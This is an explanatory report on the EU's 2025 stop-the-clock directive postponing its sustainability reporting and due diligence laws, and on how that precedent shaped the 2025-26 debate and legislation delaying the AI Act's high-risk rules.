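# The EU's 2025 delay of its sustainability laws as a model for delaying the AI Act

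## How the EU delayed its sustainability laws in 2025

In April 2025, the European Union adopted the stop-the-clock directive, which postponed two sustainability laws before most of the companies they covered had to comply. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to report on environmental and social matters. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) requires large companies to check their supply chains for harm to people and the environment. Lawmakers passed the delay as a short bill about dates while they were still negotiating a second bill to reduce the companies' duties. Governments and industry soon proposed the same approach for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and critics cited the sustainability case as a warning. A delay of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems became law in July 2026.

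### Why an adopted law can still be postponed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws of this kind. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, must then adopt the same text. The law is published in the Official Journal and enters into force, usually twenty days later. It is then part of EU law, but companies only have to comply from the application date, which lawmakers set in the text and which can be years later. The delay gives companies time to prepare and officials time to write guidance and technical rules. For example, the CSRD entered into force on 5 January 2023, and the first companies had to report under it in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the bill that became the stop-the-clock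 directive.

Because the application date is part of the law, neither the Commission nor a national government can suspend it by announcement. The European Commission wrote that "these dates can only be modified through action at EU level," which in practice means a second law that has to go through Parliament and Council like the first. A stop-the-clock law is an amending law that moves the application dates of another law without changing that law's duties. If it is not in force when the old date arrives, the old duties start to bind, even if every institution involved wants them postponed.

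The CSRD and the CSDDD are directives, which set a result that each member state must achieve by passing national rules, a step called transposition. The law that delayed them is also a directive, so member states had to pass each postponement of companies' duties into national law as well. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so an amending regulation can move its dates for the whole EU at once.

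### What the two laws require

The CSRD originally covered all large companies, small and medium-sized companies with securities on an EU stock market, and some non-EU companies with substantial business in the EU. A company counted as large if it exceeded two of three limits: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in total assets. Companies covered by the directive must report under detailed common standards, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, and publish an auditor's opinion with the report. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers on simplification omnibus I and II*, they must report both how sustainability risks affect the business and how the business affects people and the environment.

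The CSDDD goes further than disclosure by requiring very large companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and the chain of businesses they deal with. The Commission estimated that it would eventually cover about 6,000 EU companies and 900 non-EU companies.

Both laws applied to companies in stages, starting with the largest, so in 2025 the EU could still postpone the dates for most of them before they had to comply.

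### Two bills on one day

On 26 February 2025 the Commission presented its sustainability omnibus, also called Omnibus I. An omnibus is a single legal act that changes several existing ones, according to the law firm Linklaters in its *EU omnibus tracker simplification of sustainability rules*. The Commission split its plans for the CSRD and the CSDDD into two bills, one to move the dates and one to change the content. Among other changes, the second bill would have taken about 80% of companies out of the CSRD by limiting it to those with more than 1,000 employees.

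The Commission put the delay in a separate bill so that it could pass quickly. Companies in the CSRD's second stage were already eight weeks into the first year on which they would have to report. A bill that rewrote two contested laws was not going to pass within a few months, but one that only changed dates might. Lawyers at Slaughter and May, in *The sustainability omnibus streamlining sustainability regulation*, expected the separation to make the delay easier to agree, possibly as early as March or April. The Commission wrote in the questions and answers that postponing the CSRD would give Parliament and Council time to agree on the substantive changes.

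The formal justification for the delay was narrower and concerned companies' costs. Without a delay, some companies would have had to build reporting systems, hire auditors and collect data to report for 2025 or 2026, and would then have lost the obligation once the second bill passed. The European Commission called these costs "unnecessary and avoidable", and Parliament and Council kept the phrase in the recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law.

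This argument depends on the second bill, because a company that the law still covers after the cuts must pay for reporting anyway, two years later. The delay could help those companies too, since the Commission also planned to shorten the reporting standards, and they might have had to rebuild systems designed for the longer version. But the main reason to postpone was that lawmakers would probably soon exempt most of the companies concerned. Lawmakers were not bound to do so, and if the cuts had failed, the whole second stage would have had to report on the new dates.

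The Commission gave a different reason for delaying the CSDDD. The largest companies would get an extra year to prepare and to read official guidelines, which the Commission now promised for July 2026. Governments would get an extra year to transpose a law whose content might change while they worked on it.

Business groups consulted by the Commission suggested a pause so that lawmakers could simplify the rules first. Civil society groups opposed a delay, saying that companies needed legal certainty and stable rules, and that guidelines could clarify the difficult parts without changing the dates. The Commission acknowledged that investors and banks would wait longer for better information and that the laws' benefits for fundamental rights would arrive later. It cited urgency as its reason for publishing only an analysis of impacts with the bill, rather than the more detailed impact assessment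 that normally accompanies a major proposal.

### Seven weeks from proposal to publication

At their summit on 20 March 2025, the EU's heads of state and government asked Parliament and the Council to adopt the delay by June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of the omnibus packages. The two institutions adopted it in less than a month.

The Council acted first. On 26 March the member states' ambassadors in Brussels agreed a mandate for negotiations with Parliament, as the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2025) shows. Belgium and the Commission each attached a statement. Such a mandate usually leads to a trilogue, in which Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate a common text. But the ambassadors had endorsed the Commission's bill without changes, so if Parliament voted for the same text, the Council only had to confirm it.

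Parliament's usual procedure would still have taken months. A committee appoints a lead member to draft a report, other members table amendments, and the committee votes before the bill reaches the full chamber. Under the urgent procedure, Parliament can skip the committee stage. On 1 April, members voted 427 to 221, with 14 abstentions, to use it, according to the European Parliament's press release of that day, *Sustainability and due diligence*. The bill then went straight to the full chamber, as Ashurst noted in *EU Parliament adopts Stop-the-clock Omnibus Proposal and process to simplify ESRS starts* (2025).

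Two days later, on 3 April, Parliament adopted the delay by 531 votes to 69, with 17 abstentions, according to its legislative record, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*. Opposition had been three times as large on the procedural vote, which suggests that many members disliked the fast track but accepted the delay. Amendments from the far left and the right ranged from outright rejection to a 15-year delay of the reporting rules, ESG Today reported in *EU Parliament Agrees to Delay Sustainability Reporting and Due Diligence Laws*. None of these passed. Agence Europe, in *EU Council adopts ‘Stop the clock’ directive* (2025), attributed the quick passage to a compromise among governments and among members of Parliament to leave the Commission's proposal unchanged.

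The Council gave its final approval on 14 April, and the directive appeared in the Official Journal on 16 April, according to the Council of the EU's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2025). It entered into force the next day. National parliaments normally have eight weeks to examine an EU bill before the Council acts on it, but the Council approved this one 47 days after the Commission proposed it. The final text contains a recital, absent from the proposal, that invokes the exception to the eight-week period for urgent cases.

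Member states then had until 31 December 2025 to write the new dates into their own law. Until a state did so, its existing CSRD rules stayed in force, as the National Law Review pointed out, so a company whose duty the EU had postponed in April could still formally be subject to the old date under national law. The CSDDD caused less trouble because its transposition deadline had not yet passed, so only states that had already transposed it needed to correct their dates.

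### The new dates

*Directive (EU) 2025/794 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) made all these changes in very little text. Its amendment to the CSRD consists of four replacement phrases, each giving a new starting year, and its amendment to the CSDDD rewrites two subparagraphs on deadlines.

| Duty and companies | Original date | Date after the directive |
|---|---|---|
| CSRD, first wave: banks, insurers, listed companies and other "public-interest entities" with more than 500 employees | Financial year 2024, report in 2025 | Unchanged |
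| CSRD, second wave: other large companies | Financial year 2025, report in 2026 | Financial year 2027, report in 2028 |
| CSRD, third wave: mainly listed small and medium-sized companies | Financial year 2026, report in 2027 | Financial year 2028, report in 2029 |
| CSRD, fourth wave: certain non-EU companies | Financial year 2028, report in 2029 | Unchanged |
| CSDDD: transposition by member states | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2027 |
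| CSDDD, first group: EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| CSDDD, second group: EU companies with more than 3,000 employees and €900 million turnover | July 2028 | Unchanged |
| CSDDD, third group: all others in scope | July 2029 | Unchanged |

For example, a family-owned machine maker with 600 employees, €120 million in turnover and a calendar financial year would belong to the second wave, because it is large but has no listed securities and is not a bank or insurer. Under the original CSRD, it had to collect data from 1 January 2025 and publish its first sustainability report in 2026. The directive moved the start of its first reporting year to 1 January 2027 and its first report to 2028. When the directive appeared in the Official Journal, the company was already three and a half months into 2025, a year it no longer had to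 report on. The Omnibus I Directive of February 2026 then removed companies of its size from the CSRD, so the 2028 report was no longer required either.

Only the first group of companies got an extra year before the CSDDD's main duties applied, which gave it the same start date as the second group. The third group's main duties still applied from July 2029, but its separate duty to report on due diligence was delayed by a year, to financial years from 2030.

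The Council soon delayed other rules in the same way. In July 2025, a month before due diligence duties for battery companies were due to apply, it adopted a law postponing them to August 2027. In November it approved a postponement of chemical labelling rules to 2028.

### The "quick fix" for companies already reporting

The directive did not change the schedule for the CSRD's first wave of companies, as Forvis Mazars noted in *Publication in the OJEU of the ‘Stop the clock’ Directive*. These companies were publishing their first reports in the first half of 2025, as the bill went through. A later starting date would have helped them little, because they had already paid most of the set-up costs that the Commission wanted to spare others.

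The Commission's second bill would also have exempted first-wave companies with between 500 and 1,000 employees, so some of them had to keep reporting under a duty they expected to lose, while the delay let larger unlisted companies wait. The reporting standards let companies leave out some of the harder information in their first year, such as the expected financial effects of certain environmental risks, but several of these allowances were due to expire, which would add to the work of companies still reporting.

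On 11 July 2025 the Commission addressed the second problem with what it called a "quick fix". It let first-wave companies leave out of their reports for financial years 2025 and 2026 whatever they had been allowed to leave out for 2024. Those with more than 750 employees also gained most of the allowances that the standards had reserved for smaller ones. The Commission did not need a new directive because the standards are in a delegated act, a law that it adopts itself under powers from Parliament and the Council, which can only object. Those powers did not cover the CSRD's own dates, so first-wave companies still had to report every year.

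### The AI Act's original timetable

The AI Act also came in stages. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 113 set four main application dates.

The AI Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025. They cover a short list of practices that lawmakers considered unacceptable, such as social scoring and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to manipulate them.

The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document how they built the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

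Most of the AI Act's remaining rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, including those for AI systems classed as high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness, grading students and several tasks in policing and border control. High-risk systems face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show before sale that the system complies.

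The same duties were due to apply from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Annex I lists the relevant product laws.

The AI Act's high-risk duties are broadly worded. For instance, the Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard has its product presumed to meet the law. Companies may use other methods, but must then show that those methods are good enough. Under Article 113, the high-risk duties for Annex III systems were to bind on 2 August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready.

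## Who cited the precedent for the AI Act in 2025, and whether the reasons matched

According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, CEN and CENELEC had planned to have the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems ready by August 2025, a year before the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply, but by mid-2025 they did not expect to adopt them until 2026. The EU had just shown, with the stop-the-clock directive on its sustainability laws, that it could move an application date quickly. Between June and November, governments, companies and trade groups called on the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. Some named the sustainability laws as a model, while others used only the phrase.

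### The Polish presidency's note

On 2 June 2025, Poland, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, circulated a ten-page paper on simplifying digital law ahead of a meeting of telecommunications ministers. Much of the paper, the Council's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), is a table of complaints with suggested remedies. One remedy is to "reuse" the sustainability omnibus's stop-the-clock mechanism for technology laws, postponing their application dates if compliance tools such as standards are not available. The paper gives as examples the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

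Poland described the table as a summary of ideas that stakeholders had raised repeatedly, not as a list of its own demands. It did not identify who had suggested what, but the paper lists the guests at a roundtable that Poland held on 10 April, a week after Parliament voted for the sustainability delay. The guests were Commission officials and 13 industry bodies, including BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

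The press attributed the idea to Poland. Bertuzzi (2025) did so the next day in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*, noting that lawmakers had already used the approach for sustainability legislation. The law firm Pinsent Masons made the same comparison. Poland openly adopted the idea when the ministers met on 6 June and its deputy minister for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted the mechanism in public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*.

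### The ministers' debate of 6 June

The ministers disagreed about how much to delay and why. Jan Kavalírek, a Czech deputy minister, wanted two more years for every part of the AI Act that did not yet apply, because companies needed more time for such a large and complex law. Karsten Wildberger of Germany was open to later deadlines because the standards were late, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Caroline Stage Olsen of Denmark went further and called for a general moratorium on new digital rules.

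Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but did not want it to become deregulation. Andrews quoted him in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." López pointed to existing help for companies, such as regulatory sandboxes, where they can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

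Only the Commission could propose the necessary law. According to Andrews, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, left open the possibility of delaying parts of the AI Act if the standards and guidelines came too late. She also warned that discussing a delay was making companies less willing to engage with the rules. The sustainability delay had passed quickly, which limited this kind of uncertainty, but the argument over the AI Act would last more than a year.

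Standerski set out Poland's conditions a few days later in an interview with Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He opposed an unconditional pause and wanted any delay to depend on whether the compliance tools were finished. He also saw a risk that a postponement could allow companies to slow down work on the standards, which they help write. He said some people feared that a date tied to the standards would never arrive, while others feared that nothing would have changed after a fixed six-month delay. The sustainability delay had not raised this problem, because the companies that benefited from it had no control over when the new dates arrived.

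In Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025), lawyers at Covington & Burling wrote that if the EU delayed the Act, "recent precedent" pointed to a simple directive or regulation that only moved the dates. They named the sustainability directive and a 2024 law that had postponed the EU's deforestation rules by a year.

### The business leaders' letter of 3 July

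The best-known call for a delay came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. Its open letter, headed "Stop the Clock", asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. The pause would cover the duties for high-risk systems, due to apply in August 2026, and those for general-purpose AI models, due to apply within a month of the letter. The signatories wanted the pause to let companies implement the rules reasonably and to allow "for further simplification of the new rules".

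The letter's full text mentions the digital omnibus that the Commission was then preparing, but not the CSRD, the CSDDD or the sustainability omnibus. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons added the sustainability comparison when they reported on the letter in *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI*. On 26 June, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for a halt until all the missing elements were in place. Stieffatre's report on that appeal, in *AI Act*, does not mention the sustainability laws either. Industry groups did cite them in March 2026, in ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*.

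News outlets disagreed about the number of signatories. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* gave 46 and Pinsent Masons gave 50. The list in RCR Wireless's July article, *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, has 50 names. Of these, 46 are companies and four are associations or alliances, including the initiative itself, which may explain AFP's lower figure. Eight more signatories joined later, so the list on the initiative's website has 58. The companies include Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral, Philips and TotalEnergies. The head of Siemens Energy also signed, though some reports listed Siemens, which is a separate company.

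The EU could hardly have passed a law in time to meet the request on general-purpose models. The duties for these models were to apply from 2 August, and Parliament's last session before the summer break began on 7 July, four days after the letter. Even the sustainability directive, which Inside Global Tech called one of the EU's fastest laws ever, had taken almost seven weeks. Standerski had acknowledged the problem in June and suggested instead an informal understanding that the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement these rules on time.

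### The civil society letter of 9 July

Six days after the business leaders' letter, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, published its *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The 43 organisations and nine individual experts who signed it included Amnesty International, Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC. They opposed delaying the AI Act or changing its content, and asked the Commission to concentrate on enforcing it.

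They cited the sustainability omnibus as a warning. They thought it showed that amendments can go far beyond their original aims, so even "targeted changes" to digital laws could weaken fundamental rights. They wrote that the package had significantly reduced the reach of the sustainability laws, and noted that the European Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared it.

The Polish note and the civil society letter referred to different bills in the same package. Poland's stakeholders meant the bill that delayed the sustainability laws, while the letter's signatories objected to the one that cut them. Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted the cuts in July 2025, so the signatories were describing a Commission proposal. But the Commission had justified the delay by pointing to the coming cuts, which gave anyone who opposed cuts to the AI Act a reason to distrust a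 delay as well.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said at an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one would deprive the AI Act of the momentum it needed to work.

### The dispute over who delayed the standards

The civil society groups also attacked the main argument for a delay. They called it "especially regrettable" that parts of industry wanted to stop the clock over missing standards, because "industry actors are currently those mainly responsible for delaying this process". They cited research by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, to support a different criticism, that industry had too much influence on the standards. The letter offers no separate evidence that industry delayed them.

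Industry groups blamed the standard-setting process for the late standards and said the delay would harm companies. The German digital association Bitkom wrote in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* that the work was moving too slowly to produce workable standards in time. It asked for 24 more months, and for the standards to draw on existing industry practice wherever possible, which suggests it thought the committees were departing from that practice too often. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's joint letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, warned that most of the standards would not be ready when the high-risk duties began.

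Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, had examined the problem in March through interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They focused on how companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, were dealing with the planned standards. The study is useful evidence of how companies saw the problem, but its authors were not neutral in the dispute. Robert Kilian signed the business leaders' letter for the German AI Association, and Mistral's chief executive also signed.

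Public officials also disagreed about who was at fault. A Commission spokesperson said in July, "It's not us developing the standards." Olsen, the Danish minister, told Stieffatre in October, "It's our fault if we're not ready" (*Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

Companies' experts help to write the standards, so industry shares some responsibility for the pace. This does not show that companies slowed the work on purpose, but the incentive Standerski described was real. A company that expects late standards to bring a later deadline has less reason to hurry them.

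The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, saw a similar risk among governments. After a roundtable in September, it described the debate as a "vicious circle" that could lead member states to put off appointing the national authorities that would enforce the AI Act. The Commission later cited these late appointments as one reason for a delay.

### The Commission's change of position

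In early July, Virkkunen said the Commission would decide by late August whether to propose a pause, according to Roccia in *A view from Brussels*. On 4 July, the day after the business leaders' letter, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier appeared to rule out a pause, saying, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period" (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025).

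Regnier's reason was legal. He said Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into the AI Act, the Commission had to enforce them, and there was "very little we can do about it". But the Commission could propose a law to change the deadlines, as it had done for the sustainability laws in February, and he mentioned in the same answer that a simplification omnibus was coming later in the year. So his statement left open an amendment to the Act, though it ruled out the Commission simply announcing a pause.

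The promised August decision did not come, and early that month Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* that it would come no earlier than September. On 16 September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential 2024 report on EU competitiveness, called for a pause to the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*). Six days later a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told members of Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium on the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). His wording still allowed a delay to part of the law.

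Denmark took over the Council presidency in July. In a note dated 23 September, it asked the other governments whether the late standards could justify a pause, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. By October, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported pausing parts of the AI Act. Some governments had said at the September roundtable that any pause should be "limited and targeted".

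On 11 November Virkkunen said publicly that the EU had a problem with the August 2026 date. The standards did not exist yet, and she told Kroet (2025), in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, that they "need to be ready one year before the next phase". Eight days later the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, under which the high-risk duties would start once standards or other support tools were available, or by a fixed final date at the latest.

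The European Commission's proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), gave several reasons for the delay. Harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools were missing, and member states were late in designating their national authorities and the conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. The Commission argued that these gaps would raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation. On how the proposal related to other EU policies, the Commission wrote only that it was "part of a series of simplification packages".

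These reasons fit the condition that Virkkunen had set in June, and everyone agreed that the standards were late. But the Commission already knew this in July, when its spokesperson refused a pause. By November the deadline was four months closer and more governments supported a delay. The United States had also threatened tariffs on countries that regulated American technology companies, though the Commission repeatedly denied giving in to outside pressure. Late standards and political pressure could each explain the timing, and both probably played a part.

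### Whether the reasons matched

Lawmakers delayed the CSRD mainly because they would probably soon remove the duties of most of the companies concerned. The main argument for delaying the AI Act was that companies would still have to comply but did not yet have the tools to do so. That argument would have held even if lawmakers had left the duties unchanged, whereas most of the case for the CSRD delay would have disappeared. A company that sells software for sorting job applications, for example, would still have wanted to see the standards before designing its tests and records around the law.

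The two arguments also imply different lengths of delay. Two extra years for the CSRD gave lawmakers time to finish the second bill. A delay based on missing standards should last until the standards exist and companies have had time to apply them, which Virkkunen said would take a year. Czechia and the business leaders requested a flat two years, which was not directly tied to that timeline.

The CSDDD is a closer match because the Commission postponed the directive's first stage partly so that companies could read guidelines it had not yet published. Under the CSRD, companies already had their reporting standards.

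The business leaders never mentioned the CSRD delay, but their second purpose, to leave time for simplifying the rules, was almost exactly the reasoning behind it. Draghi's argument was similar, since a pause to study a law's drawbacks makes most sense if lawmakers might then change it. Poland cited the sustainability precedent in its note but gave a different reason for following it.

Missing standards were also a weaker reason than some supporters suggested. Olsen asked what the point of the rules was if companies could not comply, but the AI Act lets companies show compliance by other methods. CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems* reports that Poland itself later urged the Commission and governments to recognise alternatives where standards were not yet available. Compliance without standards would have been harder and more expensive, particularly for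 small firms, but still possible. The shortage of conformity assessment bodies was a more serious obstacle for any system that needs an outside assessment, because a company cannot do that assessment itself.

The deforestation law that the Covington lawyers mentioned resembles the AI case more closely. It requires companies that sell products such as cocoa, coffee, soya and wood in the EU to show that the products are legal and deforestation-free, and to file a statement in an EU information system. In December 2024 the EU postponed it by 12 months. In September 2025 the Commission signalled another year's delay because the information system would probably not cope with the expected volume, according to Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation free products regulation another postponement on the cards* (2025). As with the AI Act, companies would have had to comply before an official tool for doing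 so was ready. The deforestation law is also a regulation like the AI Act, not a directive.

Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation regulation officially postponed again* (2025) reported that the second delay became law in December 2025. By then it did more than change dates, because Parliament and the Council had also removed printed products from the law and told the Commission to review the burden on small businesses by 30 April 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Deforestation law*.

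## How the AI Act delay was designed and passed

In February 2025 the Commission put the new dates for the sustainability laws in one bill and the cuts in another. For the AI Act it put the delay and the other changes in a single bill, the AI Omnibus, which it proposed on 19 November 2025. Companies would get the delay only once Parliament and the Council agreed on the rest of the bill, which covered matters ranging from staff training to the division of enforcement work between the Commission and national authorities. Lawmakers had a little over eight months before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply.

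### One bill instead of two

The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued for splitting the bill in *AI omnibus*, published on 16 February 2026. It thought the need for a delay was widely accepted, but that lawmakers would have to rush the bill's other changes for the delay to take effect in time, choosing "urgency over quality". EU laws passed under the ordinary procedure had taken about 20 months on average between 2019 and 2024, and the AI Act had taken 39. The association wanted Parliament and the Council to request a separate bill that only moved the dates, and to adopt it under an accelerated procedure.

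DIGITALEUROPE wanted the delay to allow time to win larger changes to the AI Act than the Commission had proposed, such as regulating AI in machinery and radio equipment mainly through those products' own safety laws. In effect, it was asking lawmakers to repeat the whole process used for the sustainability laws, with a quick delay followed by a longer negotiation over the content.

On 12 March, 48 business groups repeated the request in the joint statement published by ERT, the European Round Table for Industry. The groups included the European associations of car makers, drug companies and medical technology firms. They asked for a standalone delay to be adopted swiftly, "as was done for the sustainability omnibus", and listed the dates of the 2025 procedure in a footnote.

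Parliament and the Council could ask for a separate bill for the delay, but only the Commission could propose one, and it never did. The recitals of the final law explain the delay and the other changes but give no reason for combining them. In 2025, however, the European Ombudsman had asked the Commission about its approach to the sustainability laws. The Commission replied that a delay without a bill changing the laws' content would have left companies unsure what it intended to do next, and might have been harder to negotiate. This is a reason to present both sets of changes on the same day, but not to merge them, since in 2025 the Commission had presented two separate bills together.

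Two other explanations are more likely, though neither is documented. The first is that governments had been negotiating the single bill for three months by March 2026, and a new proposal would have disrupted that work. The second is that a separate delay would have removed the time pressure to pass the Commission's other changes. DIGITALEUROPE saw that pressure as a defect, but it helped the Commission, which wanted its own limited list of changes adopted by the summer. There was still time to split the bill. At the pace of the stop-the-clock directive, a delay proposed on the day of the joint statement would have appeared in the Official Journal on 30 April.

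### Fixed dates instead of a trigger

The stop-the-clock directive had replaced one set of dates with another. Under the Commission's plan for the AI Act, the dates would depend on when the Commission decided that standards or other adequate support for companies were available, as the Danish presidency explained to the other governments in a note of 10 December, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025). The high-risk duties would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to AI in products covered by Annex I twelve months after it. If the Commission made no such decision in time, the duties would apply to the two groups on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

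For example, if the Commission had declared the support ready on 1 February 2027, the duties would have applied to software that sorts job applications from 1 August 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 1 February 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date for the job-application software, because the final date would have come first.

This design matched the Commission's reason for the delay because the extra time would end soon after the standards arrived. DIGITALEUROPE accepted the reasoning but objected to making the dates depend on the Commission's judgement. It said companies typically needed at least twelve months to build a published standard into their products and procedures. Commission vice-president Virkkunen had also spoken of a year, eight days before the Commission proposed six months for Annex III systems.

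The Commission would also have decided for itself what counted as adequate support, and it could have relied on guidance instead of finished standards. The Danish note offered governments several alternatives, including a stronger role in that assessment and a timetable that did not depend on support measures.

By late February, Cyprus, which had taken over the presidency, had put fixed dates into its compromise text. In written comments on that version of the European Commission's bill, Denmark welcomed the change and Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. Parliament and the Council kept only the final dates in the adopted AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They wrote in its recitals that they wanted to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays.

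| Duties | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 6 months later | 2 December 2026 |

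The fixed dates also removed a risk that Poland's Standerski had described. Under the trigger, companies could have put off their own duties, until the final dates at the latest, by slowing down work on the standards.

The drawback is that the duties will now apply even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers pass another delay. Parliament and the Council said the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time", but only in a recital, which does not bind the Commission as an article would. Denmark had wanted guidance on the high-risk duties at least six months before they applied. The final law sets a few such deadlines. By 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale. Its guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety law are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the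 Annex I date.

Moving the dates has a more lasting effect under the AI Act than it had under the CSRD. On its own, the CSRD delay would have let a company skip two annual reports before it had to start reporting. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a program for sorting job applications in October 2027 can keep selling it after 2 December without meeting the high-risk duties, provided it leaves the design unchanged. Under the original date, the program would have had to comply from its first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

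### The dispute over urgent law-making

The Commission's internal "Better Regulation" rules normally require an impact assessment and a public consultation before it proposes a law with significant effects. The Commission skipped both for the sustainability omnibus, citing urgency.

Eight campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, on 18 April 2025, according to ClientEarth, one of the eight. The delay was already in force by then, and the complaint, which became case 983/2025/MAS, concerned only the other bill's changes to the CSDDD.

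In its defence, the Commission described the rules as internal instructions that allowed exceptions in urgent cases, and said urgency could not be limited to sudden or unexpected events. It argued that the economy had deteriorated since lawmakers adopted the CSRD and the CSDDD, and that companies and governments needed to know about any changes well before the next deadlines. It also pointed to the analysis it had published with the bills, a 2023 call for evidence that drew more than 190 responses, and meetings with stakeholders in February 2025.

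The complainants answered that the call for evidence and two events in 2024 had dealt with the CSRD, not the CSDDD. They also questioned the Commission's reliance on its original impact assessment, which had supported broad duties. They argued that if circumstances had changed enough to justify cutting those duties, the Commission should have gathered new evidence. The Commission had updated its cost estimates, but these mostly measured what companies would save and could not show what workers or communities along supply chains would lose.

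The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, largely agreed with the complainants about the procedure. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) was issued on 25 November, six days after the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus. She found maladministration in this case and two others taken together. The Commission had interpreted urgency too broadly and had not properly justified or recorded its exceptions. In the sustainability case, it had also given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the proposal.

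Anjinho could recommend changes but could not annul a law. The Commission promised to record its reasons for future exceptions and to publish its evidence within three months of proposing an urgent bill. In April 2026 it listed criteria for urgency, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho thought this criterion too vague, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026). She also doubted that three months was soon enough for bills that pass quickly. The stop-the-clock directive entered into force less than three months after it was proposed, although the Commission had published its analysis with that bill. Anjinho closed the case on 23 June with no further inquiries, but said she would monitor how the Commission applied its revised rules.

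Civil society groups made a similar complaint about the AI Omnibus, but to Parliament and the governments rather than the Ombudsman. On 15 April 2026, 41 organisations and experts urged lawmakers to reject it, according to EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026). In the full text, Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, they wrote that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and not consulted the public adequately. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) added that the Commission had relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and made too little use of the Advisory Forum, a stakeholder body created by the AI Act.

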